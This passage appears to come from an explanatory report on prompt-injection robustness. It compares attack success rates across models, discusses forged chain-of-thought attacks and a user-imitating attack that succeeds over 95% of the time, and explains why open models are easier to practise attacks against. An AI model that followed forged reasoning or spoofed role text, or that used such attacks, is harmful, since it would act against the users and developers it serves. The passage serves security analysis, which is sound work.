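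Even a long run of failed attacks leaves some risk. Willison (2026) discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, but still advised against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage. He thought developers' training was making attacks much harder, but that someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. By a standard rule of thumb, after *n* independent attempts without a success, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which here is 0.05%, or 500 successes in a million attempts. That limit applies only to attacks like the ones people tried, and a new kind of attack could succeed far more often.

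In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly warned that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Opus 5 had a 2% failure rate over 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, but in the autumn tests by Edelman and colleagues, a new kind of attack that imitated a user succeeded more than 95% of the time. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the attacker in the autumn tests had more freedom than a careful product would allow. Still, a model that had learned to rely on its role tags should have done well on both.

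### Open and closed models

In the original CoT Forgery tests, the closed model o4-mini did about as badly as the open gpt-oss. A clearer gap between closed and open models may have opened since then. Ye and colleagues' June note about improved resistance refers only to closed models, and Gray Swan's comparison above includes only closed models. Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments suggest that at least one recent open model remained weak against ordinary injection. Their attacker succeeded on 81.3% of tasks against an undefended Qwen3.6-27B, with up to 800 attempts per task. Attacks on Opus 5, which is closed, succeeded in 13 of 40 coding scenarios within 200 attempts. The tasks, attackers and attempt limits differ, so these results can't establish how much safer Opus 5 is. Establishing whether open models have fallen behind against forged reasoning would require testing both kinds of model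 with the same forgeries.

Open models have some lasting disadvantages. An attacker can practise on a private copy as often as they like, with no provider to notice failed attempts or close the account, and then use an attack that works against a company running the same model. The company also has to supply its own safeguards, and Anthropic's browser results suggest how much difference those can make.

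Old versions also stay in use, because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. A copy of gpt-oss-20b from August 2025 is as easy to fool with forged reasoning in December 2026 as it was when Ye and Cui entered the contest, unless its owner has retrained it or added other protections.
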